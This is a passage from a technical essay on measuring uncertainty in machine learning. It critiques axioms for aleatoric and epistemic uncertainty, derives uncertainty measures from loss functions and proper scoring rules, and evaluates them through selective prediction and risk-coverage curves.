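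This doubt applies less directly to the entropy decomposition used in machine learning, because the sum follows from the chain rule of entropy and doesn't have to be stipulated. One can still ask whether "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are the right names for its two terms.

### Whether there is one concept

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that at least two definitions of epistemic uncertainty used in machine learning can conflict. One equates it with mutual information, and the other with the part of the uncertainty that vanishes with more training data. In the proof, a hidden coin toss determines the outcome at a test input, but data from the usual source carry no information about the toss. Mutual information therefore stays at 1 bit however much of this data the learner collects, and the aleatoric term is zero. The bit is not epistemic by the second definition,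 because more training data never removes it, although a single observation from another source would.

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, show that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the choice of model class. They trained neural networks on an artificial two-class problem with known probabilities. With 20,000 examples, networks with one or two hidden units remained more uncertain than the true distribution. Wider networks removed this excess uncertainty, but more data would not have, so a researcher who considers data the only remedy would call it aleatoric. In a related experiment, a network trained on few examples was overconfident, and more data made it more uncertain while bringing its predictions closer to the truth.

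Yusuf Sale and colleagues defended the aleatoric–epistemic distinction in another paper from 2026. Alamri and colleagues summarise it as arguing that the distinction is always relative to a stated set-up, and that the alleged failures come from particular mathematical frameworks. The two papers agree more than they first appear to, since both hold that the terms have a clear meaning once one says what is allowed to change. But on either view, few properties would hold in every set-up.

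"Epistemic uncertainty" can also refer to either a model's confidence or its error. Sam Goring and colleagues, in *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions*, define it by the second-order distribution Q alone, so two agents who are both certain have the same epistemic uncertainty even if one is right and the other wrong. Paplhám and colleagues define it by regret, which gives the two agents different values. Goring and colleagues object that definitions of this kind confuse confidence with calibration.

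Confidence and regret are both coherent quantities, but Axiom A1 holds only for confidence. It fails for regret because a model that puts all its weight on the wrong θ still loses more than the best possible prediction would. So the first premise is true only in a restricted form. We can work out some of a quantity's properties in advance once we have specified the quantity and the set-up.

### Whether the axioms describe it

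Even with the quantity fixed, some of the listed axioms are hard to justify. A2 treats the uniform Q as complete ignorance, and Wimmer and colleagues themselves mention the objection that a uniform distribution cannot represent ignorance. One problem is that whether a distribution is uniform depends on how one describes the unknown. If θ is the probability of rain on any one day, and days are independent given θ, then θ² is the probability of rain on two given days. A uniform distribution over θ gives a 50 per cent chance that θ² is below 1/4, whereas a uniform distribution over θ² gives a 25 per cent chance. A learner who knows nothing about θ presumably knows nothing about θ² either, but cannot assign a uniform distribution to both.

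A5 has a similar problem, since a shift that preserves distances between probabilities does not preserve distances between log-odds. Alamri and colleagues illustrate this by moving a credal set towards a corner of the space of probabilities. Its area in probabilities stays at 0.0225, but its area in log-odds grows from 0.76 to 2.2.

Goring and colleagues raise a more serious objection to the regression axioms of Bülte and colleagues. Some of these axioms use variance to compare how spread out distributions are, for example by requiring that aleatoric uncertainty not fall as the variance of the outcome rises. Goring and colleagues call this circular because it almost guarantees that variance, used as an uncertainty measure, will satisfy the axioms. They add that variance cannot compare Cauchy distributions, even though some are clearly more concentrated than others. These distributions are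 bell-shaped, but their tails are so heavy that their variance is undefined.

The charge is fair for the axioms that mention variance, but it does not explain the whole assessment, because the variance-based measure fails A1 and the strict form of the spread axiom in Bülte and colleagues' own analysis.

Goring and colleagues replace variance with an ordering they call levelling. One distribution is a levelling of another if it results from moving probability from high-density regions to low-density ones, at most until their densities are equal. This makes the density more even, as a transfer from rich to poor does with wealth.

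Levelling a distribution should raise its uncertainty, but it can lower its variance. Suppose the outcome is equally likely to lie in either of two intervals, each 0.1 wide, centred at −5 and 5. The variance is about 25. Spreading the probability evenly from −5.05 to 5.05 is a levelling, but it reduces the variance to 8.5. Goring and colleagues argue that variance gives the wrong result in such cases. For a forecast, I would say that depends on what the forecast is used for.

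Someone who must predict a single number under squared-error loss does worse with the two intervals. But someone who must search everywhere the outcome could be has 0.2 units to search in the first case and 10.1 in the second.

The charge of circularity also applies to levelling. Goring and colleagues measure uncertainty by the size of the smallest region that holds a given share of the probability. They first prove that levelling never shrinks this region, and four of their six axioms then follow almost immediately for epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty. They anticipate the charge and reply that their notion of equal spread amounts to being equally far from a uniform distribution under a broad class of divergences. This makes the ordering less arbitrary, but it gives someone with a squared-error loss no reason to adopt it.

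Goring and colleagues also reject the "only if" half of A1, because their measure is a volume and a finite set of points has no volume. They suggest that epistemic uncertainty should instead be zero exactly when the support of Q has zero volume. If applied directly to an ensemble with two members at 0.1 and 0.9, this rule would give zero epistemic uncertainty, which is hard to accept. Their theory assumes that distributions have densities, which they list as a limitation, so a user would first have to smooth the ensemble into a continuous Q.

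They also drop the spread axiom for total uncertainty, because their total falls when a confidently wrong belief widens to include the truth. And they drop the requirement that epistemic uncertainty not exceed total uncertainty, because their two quantities are volumes in different spaces. All three decisions can reasonably be defended, but each removes an axiom that their measure fails. *Not Just How Much, But Where* instead proposes its measure even though the measure violates some axioms.

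Undemanding axioms withstand these objections best. González-García and colleagues call theirs "regularity and consistency requirements" and deliberately do not treat more specialised properties as axioms. A credal set with only one distribution shows the advantage. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) notes that some researchers want a credal measure to reflect pure aleatoric uncertainty in this case, while a measure of epistemic uncertainty should be zero. González-García and colleagues require only that the value depend on that one distribution, which allows both. Such axioms are easy to accept but exclude few measures.

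### Whether breaking an axiom is a defect

The third premise cannot hold for the full classification list, because A2 and the strict version of A3 are incompatible and every measure would therefore be defective. Someone has to decide which axiom to give up, and the measure's intended use is a sensible basis for that decision.

Active learning, in which the learner chooses which inputs to have labelled, provides an example. Mutual information is the number of bits that one label is expected to reveal about θ. It is higher for the half-and-half Q than for the uniform Q, so a learner that can get only one label should prefer an input with the half-and-half Q, although A2 ranks the uniform Q highest. With hundreds of labels for similar inputs, the learner can learn more in the uniform case, because the first label resolves so little of the uncertainty about θ.

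Alamri and colleagues accordingly treat A2, A3 and A5 as constraints on modelling choices, not as universal requirements. A5 suits someone who scores predictions by squared error. If the true probability is 0.55 and the model predicts 0.45, the excess squared error in the probability is 0.01, and it is the same if the true probability is 0.101 and the model predicts 0.001. Under logarithmic loss, the excess is 0.03 bits in the first case and 0.54 bits in the second, about 18 times as much. For someone who uses logarithmic loss, a measure that ignored the location of the disagreement would miss most of that difference.

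Even a negative entropy can be harmless when the values are used only to rank forecasts. Changing the unit of the outcome from metres to centimetres adds the same constant to the entropy of every forecast, so their order stays the same, and someone who abstains on the most uncertain tenth of the inputs will abstain on the same ones. But someone who uses the values as weights for combining sensors needs a scale whose zero does not depend on the unit.

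Measures that break an axiom have also scored best on benchmarks. In Goring and colleagues' experiments on selective prediction, the version of their total-uncertainty measure that averages over all region sizes did best on all three artificial datasets, although it violates the spread axiom. A defender of axioms can reply that the benchmark may be at fault, and this case supports the reply. The measures had access to the true density, which no user has, so the result is weak evidence of how well the measure works in practice. When the experimenters substituted an estimate from one of the ten ensemble members, the same measure did worse than its competitors on the two datasets with a single peak and only slightly better on the one with two peaks.

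Another reply is that checking axioms can reveal errors that are lost in an average. Several proposed measures of epistemic uncertainty reverse or modify the divergence in mutual information. Alamri and colleagues consider two members that predict (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Mutual information is 0.19 bits, but "reverse mutual information", which measures the divergence from the average prediction to each member, is infinite. This happens whenever some members, but not all, give a class zero probability. Neural networks rarely output an exact zero, but random forests often do. If 20 of 10,000 test inputs were affected, the fault could change an error rate by at most 0.2 percentage points, so a benchmark might never show it. An axiom requiring measures to be bounded rules out reverse mutual information.

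The third premise is therefore too strong. Breaking a consistency requirement such as boundedness is a defect for almost any use, but breaking A2 or A5 is a reason to check which inputs the measure will rank differently and whether the user wants them ranked that way.

### Whether passing every axiom is enough

The measure that Moral-García and Abellán recommend is a good test of the fourth premise. In Moral-García and Abellán (2020), in *Maximum of entropy for belief intervals under Evidence Theory*, the original version is the upper entropy, the highest Shannon entropy of any probability distribution compatible with the mass function. They describe it as the only measure in evidence theory with all the necessary properties and behaviours, but notably complex to compute. The version for belief intervals is easier. With two outcomes, a and b, the two versions agree:

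| Evidence | Probability of a | Upper entropy (bits) | Generalised Hartley (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mass on {a, b} | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half on {a}, half on {a, b} | 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Half on {a}, half on {b} | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is total ignorance and the last is a coin known to be fair. Probabilistic consistency and set consistency together require a measure of total uncertainty to give both rows the same value. In the second row, half of the evidence favours a, but the upper entropy is still the same. Subtracting the generalised Hartley measure, which captures non-specificity, recovers the differences, but the upper entropy alone does not help someone decide whether to gather more evidence.

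*Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* reports that the generalised Hartley measure satisfies all six axioms for credal measures of epistemic uncertainty, while the volume of the credal set and the difference between its highest and lowest entropy each fail one. But for a general credal set, the generalised Hartley measure requires a sum over subsets of the classes, which is infeasible to compute in large problems because 1,000 classes have about 10³⁰¹ subsets.

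Measures can also satisfy the same axioms but rank inputs differently. Giving each class its own positive weight in the variance-based measure for classification doesn't change which of the epistemic axioms A0, A1, A3 and A5 it satisfies. Suppose the members of an ensemble disagree about classes 1 and 2 on one scan, with a variance of 0.02 for each class, and about classes 2 and 3 on another, with a variance of 0.03 for each. With every weight set to 1, the second scan is more uncertain (0.06 versus 0.04). If class 1 is a dangerous tumour and its weight is raised to 5, the first scan is more uncertain (0.12 versus 0.06).

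Goring and colleagues give another example, using two beta distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. Beta(0.5, 0.5) peaks at both ends, and Beta(2, 2) peaks in the middle. The smallest region that holds 50 per cent of the probability has a length of 0.29 for the first and 0.35 for the second. For 90 per cent of the probability, the lengths are 0.84 and 0.73, so the order reverses. Both the 50 per cent and the 90 per cent lengths satisfy the same axioms for epistemic uncertainty.

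The fourth premise therefore fails, but supporters of axioms who also test their measures on tasks, such as González-García and colleagues, do not need it. When several measures satisfy the axioms, choosing between them requires knowing how they will be used, including, for example, how much harm a wrong prediction would do.

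## Deriving the uncertainty measure from the loss

If the right measure depends on its use, one can derive the measure from that use. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) does this, starting from the decision someone has to make and the loss from each mistake. The idea is older than modern machine learning. The statistician Morris DeGroot published a version in 1962, and Philip Dawid developed it in a 1998 technical report. Grünwald and Dawid (2004) give a published account in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*.

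### Uncertainty as the lowest expected loss

Suppose someone has to choose an action a before learning the outcome y, and ℓ(a, y) is the resulting loss. If p is the person's belief about y, the best action is the one with the lowest expected loss under p. The uncertainty of the belief is that lowest expected loss:

$$H_\ell(p) = \min_a \, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\,[\ell(a,y)] .$$

Suppose that treating a healthy patient has a loss of 1, leaving a sick patient untreated has a loss of 9, and correct decisions have no loss. If the probability of disease is p, treatment has an expected loss of 1 − p and no treatment has an expected loss of 9p, so the doctor should treat whenever p is above 0.1. Uncertainty, the expected loss of the better decision, is 0.9 at p = 0.1 but only 0.5 at p = 0.5, where the diagnosis is less certain but treatment is clearly better.

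*Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) shows that any choice between two actions, each right in one of two possible states, gives a triangular measure like this one, which peaks at the probability where the best action changes. The paper calls this quantity the "cost of uncertainty", which is arguably a better name because the measure depends on the stakes as well as the belief.

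Familiar measures follow from familiar losses. If the action is a single number a and the loss is (a − y)², the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[(a-y)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(y) + (a-\mathbb{E}[y])^2 .$$

The best action is the mean, which leaves the variance. If the action is a probability distribution q and the loss is −log q(y), the expected loss is

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q),$$

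where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The best action is to report q = p, which leaves the Shannon entropy. Variance and entropy are therefore the right measures for two different decisions.

Less familiar losses give less familiar uncertainty measures. Bickford Smith and colleagues, for example, multiply the squared error by y when y is positive and by zero otherwise. Under this loss, a person who is sure that y is negative has no uncertainty, however little they know about its exact value.

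### Proper scoring rules

When the action is a probabilistic forecast θ̂, the loss ℓ(θ̂, y) is a scoring rule. Its expected value when the true probabilities are θ is L(θ̂, θ). The rule is proper if L(θ, θ) ≤ L(θ̂, θ) for every θ̂ and θ, so forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting their true belief. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss.

Some natural-looking rules are improper. Suppose the loss is 1 minus the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 expects a loss of 0.42 from reporting 0.7, but only 0.30 from reporting 1, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

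Grünwald and Dawid show how to turn almost any decision problem into a proper scoring rule. A forecast's score is the loss from the action that would be best if the forecast were true. The lowest expected loss is the same as in the original problem. In the medical example, a forecast below 0.1 gets a loss of 9 if the patient is sick, and a forecast above 0.1 gets a loss of 1 if the patient is healthy. This rule is not strictly proper, because forecasts of 0.3 and 0.8 both lead to treatment and so always get the same score.

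The expected loss of a forecast splits into two parts:

$$L(\hat\theta,\theta) = H_\ell(\theta) + D_\ell(\hat\theta,\theta).$$

The first part remains even if the forecast is exactly right, and the second is the excess loss from reporting θ̂ when the truth is θ. A learner does not know θ and has only the second-order distribution Q. Its best forecast under any proper rule is the average θ̄, and averaging the equation over Q gives

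$$\underbrace{H_\ell(\bar\theta)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}[H_\ell(\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}[D_\ell(\bar\theta,\theta)]}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

Total uncertainty is the loss the learner expects. Aleatoric uncertainty is the loss it would expect if it were given θ before forecasting. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the two, or how much the learner expects being given θ to reduce its loss.

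Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier proposed this family of measures in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024), and Kotelevskii and Panov developed it independently the same year. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) works out three cases. In the table, m is the most probable class under θ̄.

| Loss | Definition | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
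|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | $-\log_2\hat\theta_y$ | $H(\bar\theta)$ | $\mathbb{E}[H(\theta)]$ | $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(\theta\,\Vert\,\bar\theta)]$ |
| Brier | $\sum_k(\hat\theta_k-1[k=y])^2$ | $1-\sum_k\bar\theta_k^2$ | $\mathbb{E}[1-\sum_k\theta_k^2]$ | $\mathbb{E}[\sum_k(\theta_k-\bar\theta_k)^2]$ |
| Zero-one | 0 if the most probable class is correct, otherwise 1 | $1-\max_k\bar\theta_k$ | $\mathbb{E}[1-\max_k\theta_k]$ | $\mathbb{E}[\max_k\theta_k-\theta_m]$ |

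The log row gives the usual entropy decomposition, and the Brier row gives the label-wise variance-based measure. The total and aleatoric entries for zero-one loss match those of the Wasserstein-based measure, but the epistemic entry differs.

Take a two-class problem and an ensemble whose two members give the positive class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, so that the average is 0.75:

| Loss | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
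|---|---|---|---|
| Log (bits) | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Brier | 0.375 | 0.33 | 0.045 |
| Zero-one | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Epistemic uncertainty is zero under zero-one loss because both members pick the positive class. Learning which of them is right would not change the choice of class, so it would not reduce the expected loss. If the second member instead gave the positive class a probability of 0.4, the average of 0.65 would still favour that class. But there would be an even chance that the true probability was 0.4, in which case switching classes would cut the error rate from 0.6 to 0.4. The expected reduction, and therefore the epistemic uncertainty, would be 0.10.

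As Hofman and colleagues note, a value of zero under zero-one loss means only that the members agree on the most probable class. They may still disagree about its probability, which would matter to an insurer who uses that probability to set a premium.

The same reasoning applies to regression, where *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) derives measures from several scores, including squared error and the logarithmic score. This reasoning also casts doubt on one of the failures that Bülte and colleagues found. When two ensemble members predict the same mean but different variances, the variance-based measure gives zero epistemic uncertainty, which violates A1. Zero is correct for someone who reports a single number and is scored by squared error, because learning the true variance would not change the number, but it is wrong for someone who has to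 report a whole density.

### Why a measure may break the location-shift axiom

Axiom A5 requires epistemic uncertainty to stay the same when all the members shift by the same amount. Whether a loss-based measure satisfies it depends on how sharply H_ℓ curves. With two classes and members that are close together,

$$\text{epistemic uncertainty} \approx \tfrac12\,\lvert H_\ell''(\bar\theta)\rvert \, \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

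For Brier loss, H_ℓ is 2θ(1 − θ), which has the same curvature everywhere. Epistemic uncertainty is therefore twice the variance, and shifting the ensemble's predictions does not change it. For log loss, the curvature is 1/(θ(1 − θ) ln 2), which is 5.8 at θ = 0.5, 16 at 0.9 and 146 at 0.99. The same disagreement therefore gives more epistemic uncertainty when predictions are near 0 or 1, which is why mutual information was higher for the shifted ensemble in the earlier A5 example.

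Some people do have such a loss. Grünwald and Dawid mention gamblers who follow the Kelly strategy to maximise the long-run growth of their wealth. If a gambler divides all their money between two outcomes according to a forecast, their growth rate falls by the excess log loss, measured in bits per bet. Overconfidence near certainty is especially expensive, because the gambler has bet almost nothing on the less likely outcome.

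With two classes, a loss-based measure can satisfy A5 only if H_ℓ is a quadratic function of θ. Apart from scale and terms that do not affect the decision, only Brier loss meets this condition. Requiring every measure to satisfy A5 therefore means requiring everyone to score probabilities by squared error.

### Axioms about preferences

The decision-theoretic approach also relies on axioms, but they concern preferences. Bickford Smith and colleagues cite von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about choices between gambles. Suppose a person can compare any two gambles, has no circular preferences, and never treats one outcome as infinitely better or worse than another. Suppose also that if they prefer gamble A to gamble B, they still prefer A when both have the same chance of being replaced by a third gamble C. Then the person chooses as if minimising the expected value of some loss function.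 The axioms do not determine which loss function, so two rational people can need different uncertainty measures.

The measure still has formal properties, but they now follow from the decision problem. Frankel and Kamenica prove that a measure of a belief's uncertainty comes from some decision problem if and only if it is concave and equals zero when the person is certain. Concavity means that news does not increase uncertainty on average, although a particular piece of news may. The value at certainty is zero because they subtract any loss the person could not have avoided even by knowing the outcome. This subtraction can change total and aleatoric uncertainty, but not epistemic uncertainty.

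These two properties let us check the classification axioms of Wimmer and colleagues. Non-negativity (A0), the weak spread axiom (A3) and the "if" half of A1 hold for every loss. The "only if" half of A1 holds when the scoring rule is strictly proper. A4 can fail. In the medical example, uncertainty falls from 0.9 to 0.5 when the probability of disease moves from 0.1 to 0.5.

The part of A2 about epistemic uncertainty fails for every loss under which uncertainty ever increases expected loss. As with mutual information, an equal mixture of certain predictions has higher epistemic uncertainty than the uniform Q. The two have the same total uncertainty, but learning θ removes all of the avoidable loss only under the mixture. Keeping A2 therefore means giving up the idea that epistemic uncertainty is the value of learning θ.

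Frankel and Kamenica also show that each measure of uncertainty corresponds to one measure of the information in a piece of news. Entropy corresponds to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and variance to the squared distance between means. A researcher who reports entropy as total uncertainty and variance as its epistemic part therefore combines measures from two different decision problems.

People who represent their knowledge by a credal set can choose the forecast with the lowest worst-case expected loss instead of committing to a single belief. Grünwald and Dawid show that, under log loss and for a closed convex set, this loss generally equals the highest entropy of any distribution in the set. This is the upper entropy that Moral-García and Abellán recommend on axiomatic grounds. Upper entropy is 1 bit both for a coin known to be fair and for total ignorance about two outcomes, because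 in both cases the safest forecast gives each outcome a probability of one half, and its expected loss is 1 bit.

### Mutual information and reducible uncertainty

Bickford Smith and colleagues distinguish between the value of learning θ and the amount by which more data would actually reduce uncertainty. If p_n is the prediction after n observations and p_∞ is the prediction after unlimited further data, they define

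$$\text{reducible uncertainty} = H_\ell(p_n) - \mathbb{E}[H_\ell(p_\infty)],$$

where the expectation is over the data that the learner would really receive. The result depends on the loss, the learning method and the way the data are gathered. The definition works for any method that turns data into predictions, even one without a second-order distribution.

Under log loss, mutual information is only an estimate of this quantity, and can be a poor one. Suppose a learner starts with a uniform Q over a coin's probability of heads and sees one toss land heads. It now gives heads a probability of 2/3, which has an entropy of 0.92 bits. Mutual information is 0.20 bits, so the expected entropy under Q after unlimited tosses is 0.72 bits. But if the coin is fair, the entropy will rise to 1 bit. The estimate has the wrong sign for this coin, although it is correct on average over coins drawn from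 the learner's Q.

In their experiments with a fair coin and with normally distributed data, mutual information was a better estimate of how much the next observation would reveal about the model's parameters than of the long-run fall in predictive entropy. This may explain why, in the active learning set-ups they studied, choosing inputs by mutual information gave better models even though current predictive entropy tended to be a better estimate of the long-run fall. A learner that retrains after every few labels benefits from short-run gains. They don't claim that this holds in general, and they note that aiming directly at better predictions can be even more effective.

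The critique undermines the common description of mutual information as the part of the uncertainty that more data will remove, though mutual information can still be useful. Since nobody has unlimited data, Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest estimating how much a finite number of further observations would reduce the uncertainty. This still requires a model of what those observations will be.

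### Unknown losses and wrong beliefs

People often don't know their loss, which makes it hard to derive an uncertainty measure from it. Bickford Smith and colleagues concede this, and suggest either using a standard loss that depends only on the probability distributions involved or treating the loss itself as random. Both options bring back some of the arbitrariness that the approach was meant to remove. Evaluation has the same difficulty, and there one can average over a range of plausible losses.

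Different users of one model may also have different losses. The doctor in the example finds a patient with a disease probability of 0.1 more uncertain than one with a probability of 0.5, while someone who only counts wrong diagnoses finds the opposite. No single number can rank the patients correctly for both. But the supplier of the model can give users the members' predictions, and each user can then apply their own formula with almost no computation. I think this largely answers the objection for users who know their own losses, though not for a supplier who has to publish one number.

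A more serious problem is that H_ℓ(θ̄) is the loss the model expects under its own beliefs, which may be wrong. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) gives a decomposition of the loss that actually occurs. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days, and a barometer could divide the days into two equal groups with rain probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. A forecaster ignores the barometer and says 0.2 every day. Under Brier loss, the forecaster expects a loss of 0.32 but actually incurs 0.44, which consists of

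- 0.02 from saying 0.2 when the overall frequency is 0.3,
- 0.08 from ignoring the barometer, and
- 0.34 from the randomness that remains when one knows the barometer reading.

The forecaster's beliefs alone are not enough to determine any of these amounts. A company can also deploy a model in a way that departs from the model's beliefs, for instance by measuring uncertainty with an ensemble but predicting with only one member. Alamri and colleagues extend the expected loss to actions other than the best one under the model's beliefs, which adds a third term to disagreement and average entropy, but this expected loss is still subjective.

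The problem affects every measure computed from Q, including those chosen for their axioms, so it gives no reason to prefer axioms. The model still has to be tested against real outcomes, and Bickford Smith and colleagues call such external evaluation crucial. The loss that defines the measure can also score this test, as the loss ℓ(a, y) from the action that is optimal under the model. This score is not enough for some tasks, such as selective prediction, where the result depends on how the inputs are ranked. Hofman and colleagues prove that the measure used for selective prediction should match the loss used on the accepted inputs.

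## Selective prediction as a test

In selective prediction, a model can abstain on some inputs and the evaluator measures its loss on the rest, which requires only ordinary labelled data. For example, a hospital might let a classifier report on most scans and send the most uncertain ones to a radiologist. If the estimator gives high uncertainty to the wrong predictions, the classifier will make few errors on the scans it keeps.

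### The risk–coverage curve

The evaluator computes the uncertainty of every test input and sorts the inputs from most to least certain. At a coverage of 20 per cent, the model accepts the most certain fifth of the inputs and abstains on the others. The risk–coverage curve plots the average loss on the accepted inputs against coverage. The area under the curve is the average of this loss over all coverages, so a smaller area is better.

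Suppose there are five scans, and the classifier gets the third and fifth most certain ones wrong:

| Coverage | Newly accepted prediction | Error rate on accepted scans |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | correct | 0 |
| 40% | correct | 0 |
| 60% | wrong | 0.33 |
| 80% | correct | 0.25 |
| 100% | wrong | 0.40 |

The area is the mean of the last column, 0.197. A random ordering would give 0.40 on average, the error rate without abstention, and an ordering with both errors last would give 0.13.

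### Chow's rule

The theory of when to abstain is much older than deep learning. As Paplhám and colleagues recount, C. K. Chow showed in 1970 that the best two-class classifier with an option to abstain applies a threshold to the conditional class probabilities. Later researchers extended the result to users who need a certain coverage or can tolerate only a certain risk. In each case the model should accept an input x when the expected loss of its prediction ŷ(x) is low enough:

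$$\text{accept } x \quad\text{if}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\theta^*(x)}\big[\ell(\hat y(x),y)\big] \le \tau .$$

Here θ*(x) is the true distribution of the outcome and τ is the threshold.

For a given coverage, a selection is optimal only when no accepted input has a higher expected loss than a rejected one. Suppose a model accepts a scan with a 30 per cent chance of error and abstains on one with a 10 per cent chance. Swapping the two would lower the expected number of errors without changing the coverage.

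The expected loss is the loss of the best possible prediction plus the regret, so it includes both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A scan may have a 30 per cent chance of error because two diseases look the same on it, or because the model has not learned to tell them apart. Someone who only wants to limit errors on the accepted scans has no reason to treat these cases differently, though someone who wants low regret does. The ideal score for selective prediction is therefore the true total uncertainty. Researchers often draw the same curves for aleatoric and epistemic measures, which Hofman and colleagues call "somewhat questionable" because those measures are not designed for the task.

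### Matching the measure to the loss

Chow's rule concerns one threshold, while the area averages over all of them. Proposition 1 of Hofman and colleagues extends the argument to the area. Let c_j be the expected loss at the input in position j, counting from the most certain. With n inputs, the expected area is

$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j \;=\; \sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j\,c_j, \qquad v_j=\frac1n\sum_{k=j}^{n}\frac1k .$$

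The weights v_j decrease from the most certain input to the least, because the most certain counts at every coverage and the least certain only at full coverage. For five inputs they are 0.457, 0.257, 0.157, 0.090 and 0.040. A sum with decreasing weights is smallest when the losses are in increasing order, so the expected area is lowest when the inputs are ordered by increasing expected loss.

The model does not have access to c_j, so it estimates it with the loss-based total uncertainty for the same loss, which is the expected loss under Q. Inputs should therefore be sorted by 1 − max_k θ̄_k if the model will be judged by error rate, and by entropy if it will be judged by log loss.

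The choice can reverse the order of two inputs when there are three classes. Suppose the model predicts (0.5, 0.5, 0) for input A and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) for input B, and has to abstain on one of them:

| Total uncertainty | A | B | Abstain on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (bits) | 1.00 | 1.37 | B |
| Brier | 0.50 | 0.56 | B |
| Zero-one | 0.50 | 0.40 | A |

If the predicted probabilities are right, abstaining on A leaves an error rate of 40 per cent and abstaining on B leaves 50 per cent. Entropy is higher for B because B has three possible classes, but the error rate depends only on the probability of the top class. If the task used log loss, abstaining on B would be correct, since the expected loss is 1.00 bit on A and 1.37 bits on B.

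Hofman and colleagues tested the proposition with random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees. One forest had 20 trees of depth 5 and predicted the type of forest on a patch of land from map data (Covertype). The other had 20 trees of depth 20 and identified poker hands (Poker Hand). In each of three runs they trained a new forest, sorted 10,000 random test inputs by total uncertainty and computed the area. The lowest value in each row is in bold:

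| Dataset | Task loss | Sorted by entropy | Sorted by Brier | Sorted by zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype | Log | 0.916 | **0.915** | 0.942 |
| Covertype | Brier | 0.368 | 0.358 | **0.356** |
| Covertype | Zero-one | 0.234 | 0.217 | **0.204** |
| Poker Hand | Log | 0.736 | **0.734** | 0.764 |
| Poker Hand | Brier | 0.295 | **0.286** | 0.290 |
| Poker Hand | Zero-one | 0.171 | 0.159 | **0.156** |

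The paper presents these results as confirming the theory, but the support is uneven. The matching measure has the lowest area in only three of the six rows, although it is never more than 0.002 above the lowest. The clearest gain is for zero-one loss on Covertype, where replacing entropy with the matching measure reduces the area by 13 per cent and the standard deviation is at most 0.004. On Poker Hand, the standard deviation for zero-one loss is 0.015, five times the gap between the two best measures. Since all the measures were used to sort predictions from the same forests, the differences within each run would be more informative, but the paper reports only means and standard deviations.

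The proposition is about the true expected losses, so the rows in which another measure did slightly better do not refute it. A forest's estimates of those losses can be wrong, and Hofman and colleagues warn that a poor approximation of Q will make the ordering less clear.

The experiment supports using total uncertainty more clearly. For every combination of dataset, task loss and uncertainty loss, sorting by total uncertainty gave a smaller area than sorting by its aleatoric or epistemic part. With zero-one loss as both the task loss and the uncertainty loss, the areas on Poker Hand were 0.156 for total, 0.236 for aleatoric and 0.193 for epistemic uncertainty. On Covertype they were 0.204, 0.225 and 0.233. The aleatoric part did better than the epistemic part on Covertype but worse on Poker Hand, so these results give little evidence of how well either part measures what it is meant to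 measure.

### Accuracy and ordering in one number

Hofman and colleagues compared measures on the same predictions. Many benchmarks instead compare whole estimators, each with its own predictor, so the area also depends on the predictor's accuracy. A classifier with a 5 per cent error rate and random uncertainty values has an expected area of 0.05. A classifier with a 30 per cent error rate has the same area if it assigns higher uncertainty to all its errors than to any correct prediction. The areas match even though the second classifier's ordering is perfect and the first's is useless.

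For this reason Paplhám and colleagues use a normalised area:

$$\text{normalised area} = \frac{\text{area}-\text{area}_{\text{best}}}{\text{area}_{\text{random}}-\text{area}_{\text{best}}} .$$

The normalised area is 0 for the best ordering of the same predictions and 1 for a random one. In the five-scan example it is (0.197 − 0.13)/(0.40 − 0.13) = 0.25. This calculation treats the ordering with both errors last as the best, but no estimator could be expected to find that ordering if the outcomes are partly random. Paplhám and colleagues instead use the ordering by true expected loss, which they approximate from repeated human labels. Normalising makes sense for comparing uncertainty estimates, but a hospital choosing between complete systems also cares about accuracy, so it should look at the ordinary area too.

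Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, listed the problems with the scores then in use and judged those scores by five requirements, which amount to axioms for evaluation scores. A score should depend on both accuracy and ordering, and improve whenever one of them improves while the other stays the same. It should be easy to interpret as a measure of how far the ordering is from the best one, and it should work with any uncertainty estimate and any loss.

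The ordinary area failed because it puts heavy weight on errors among the most certain predictions. Suppose again that two of five predictions are wrong. If the errors are in first and last place, three of the six pairs of a correct and a wrong prediction are in the right order. If they are in second and third place, only two pairs are. The first ordering is better by this count, but its area is worse, at 0.50 compared with 0.41 for the second.

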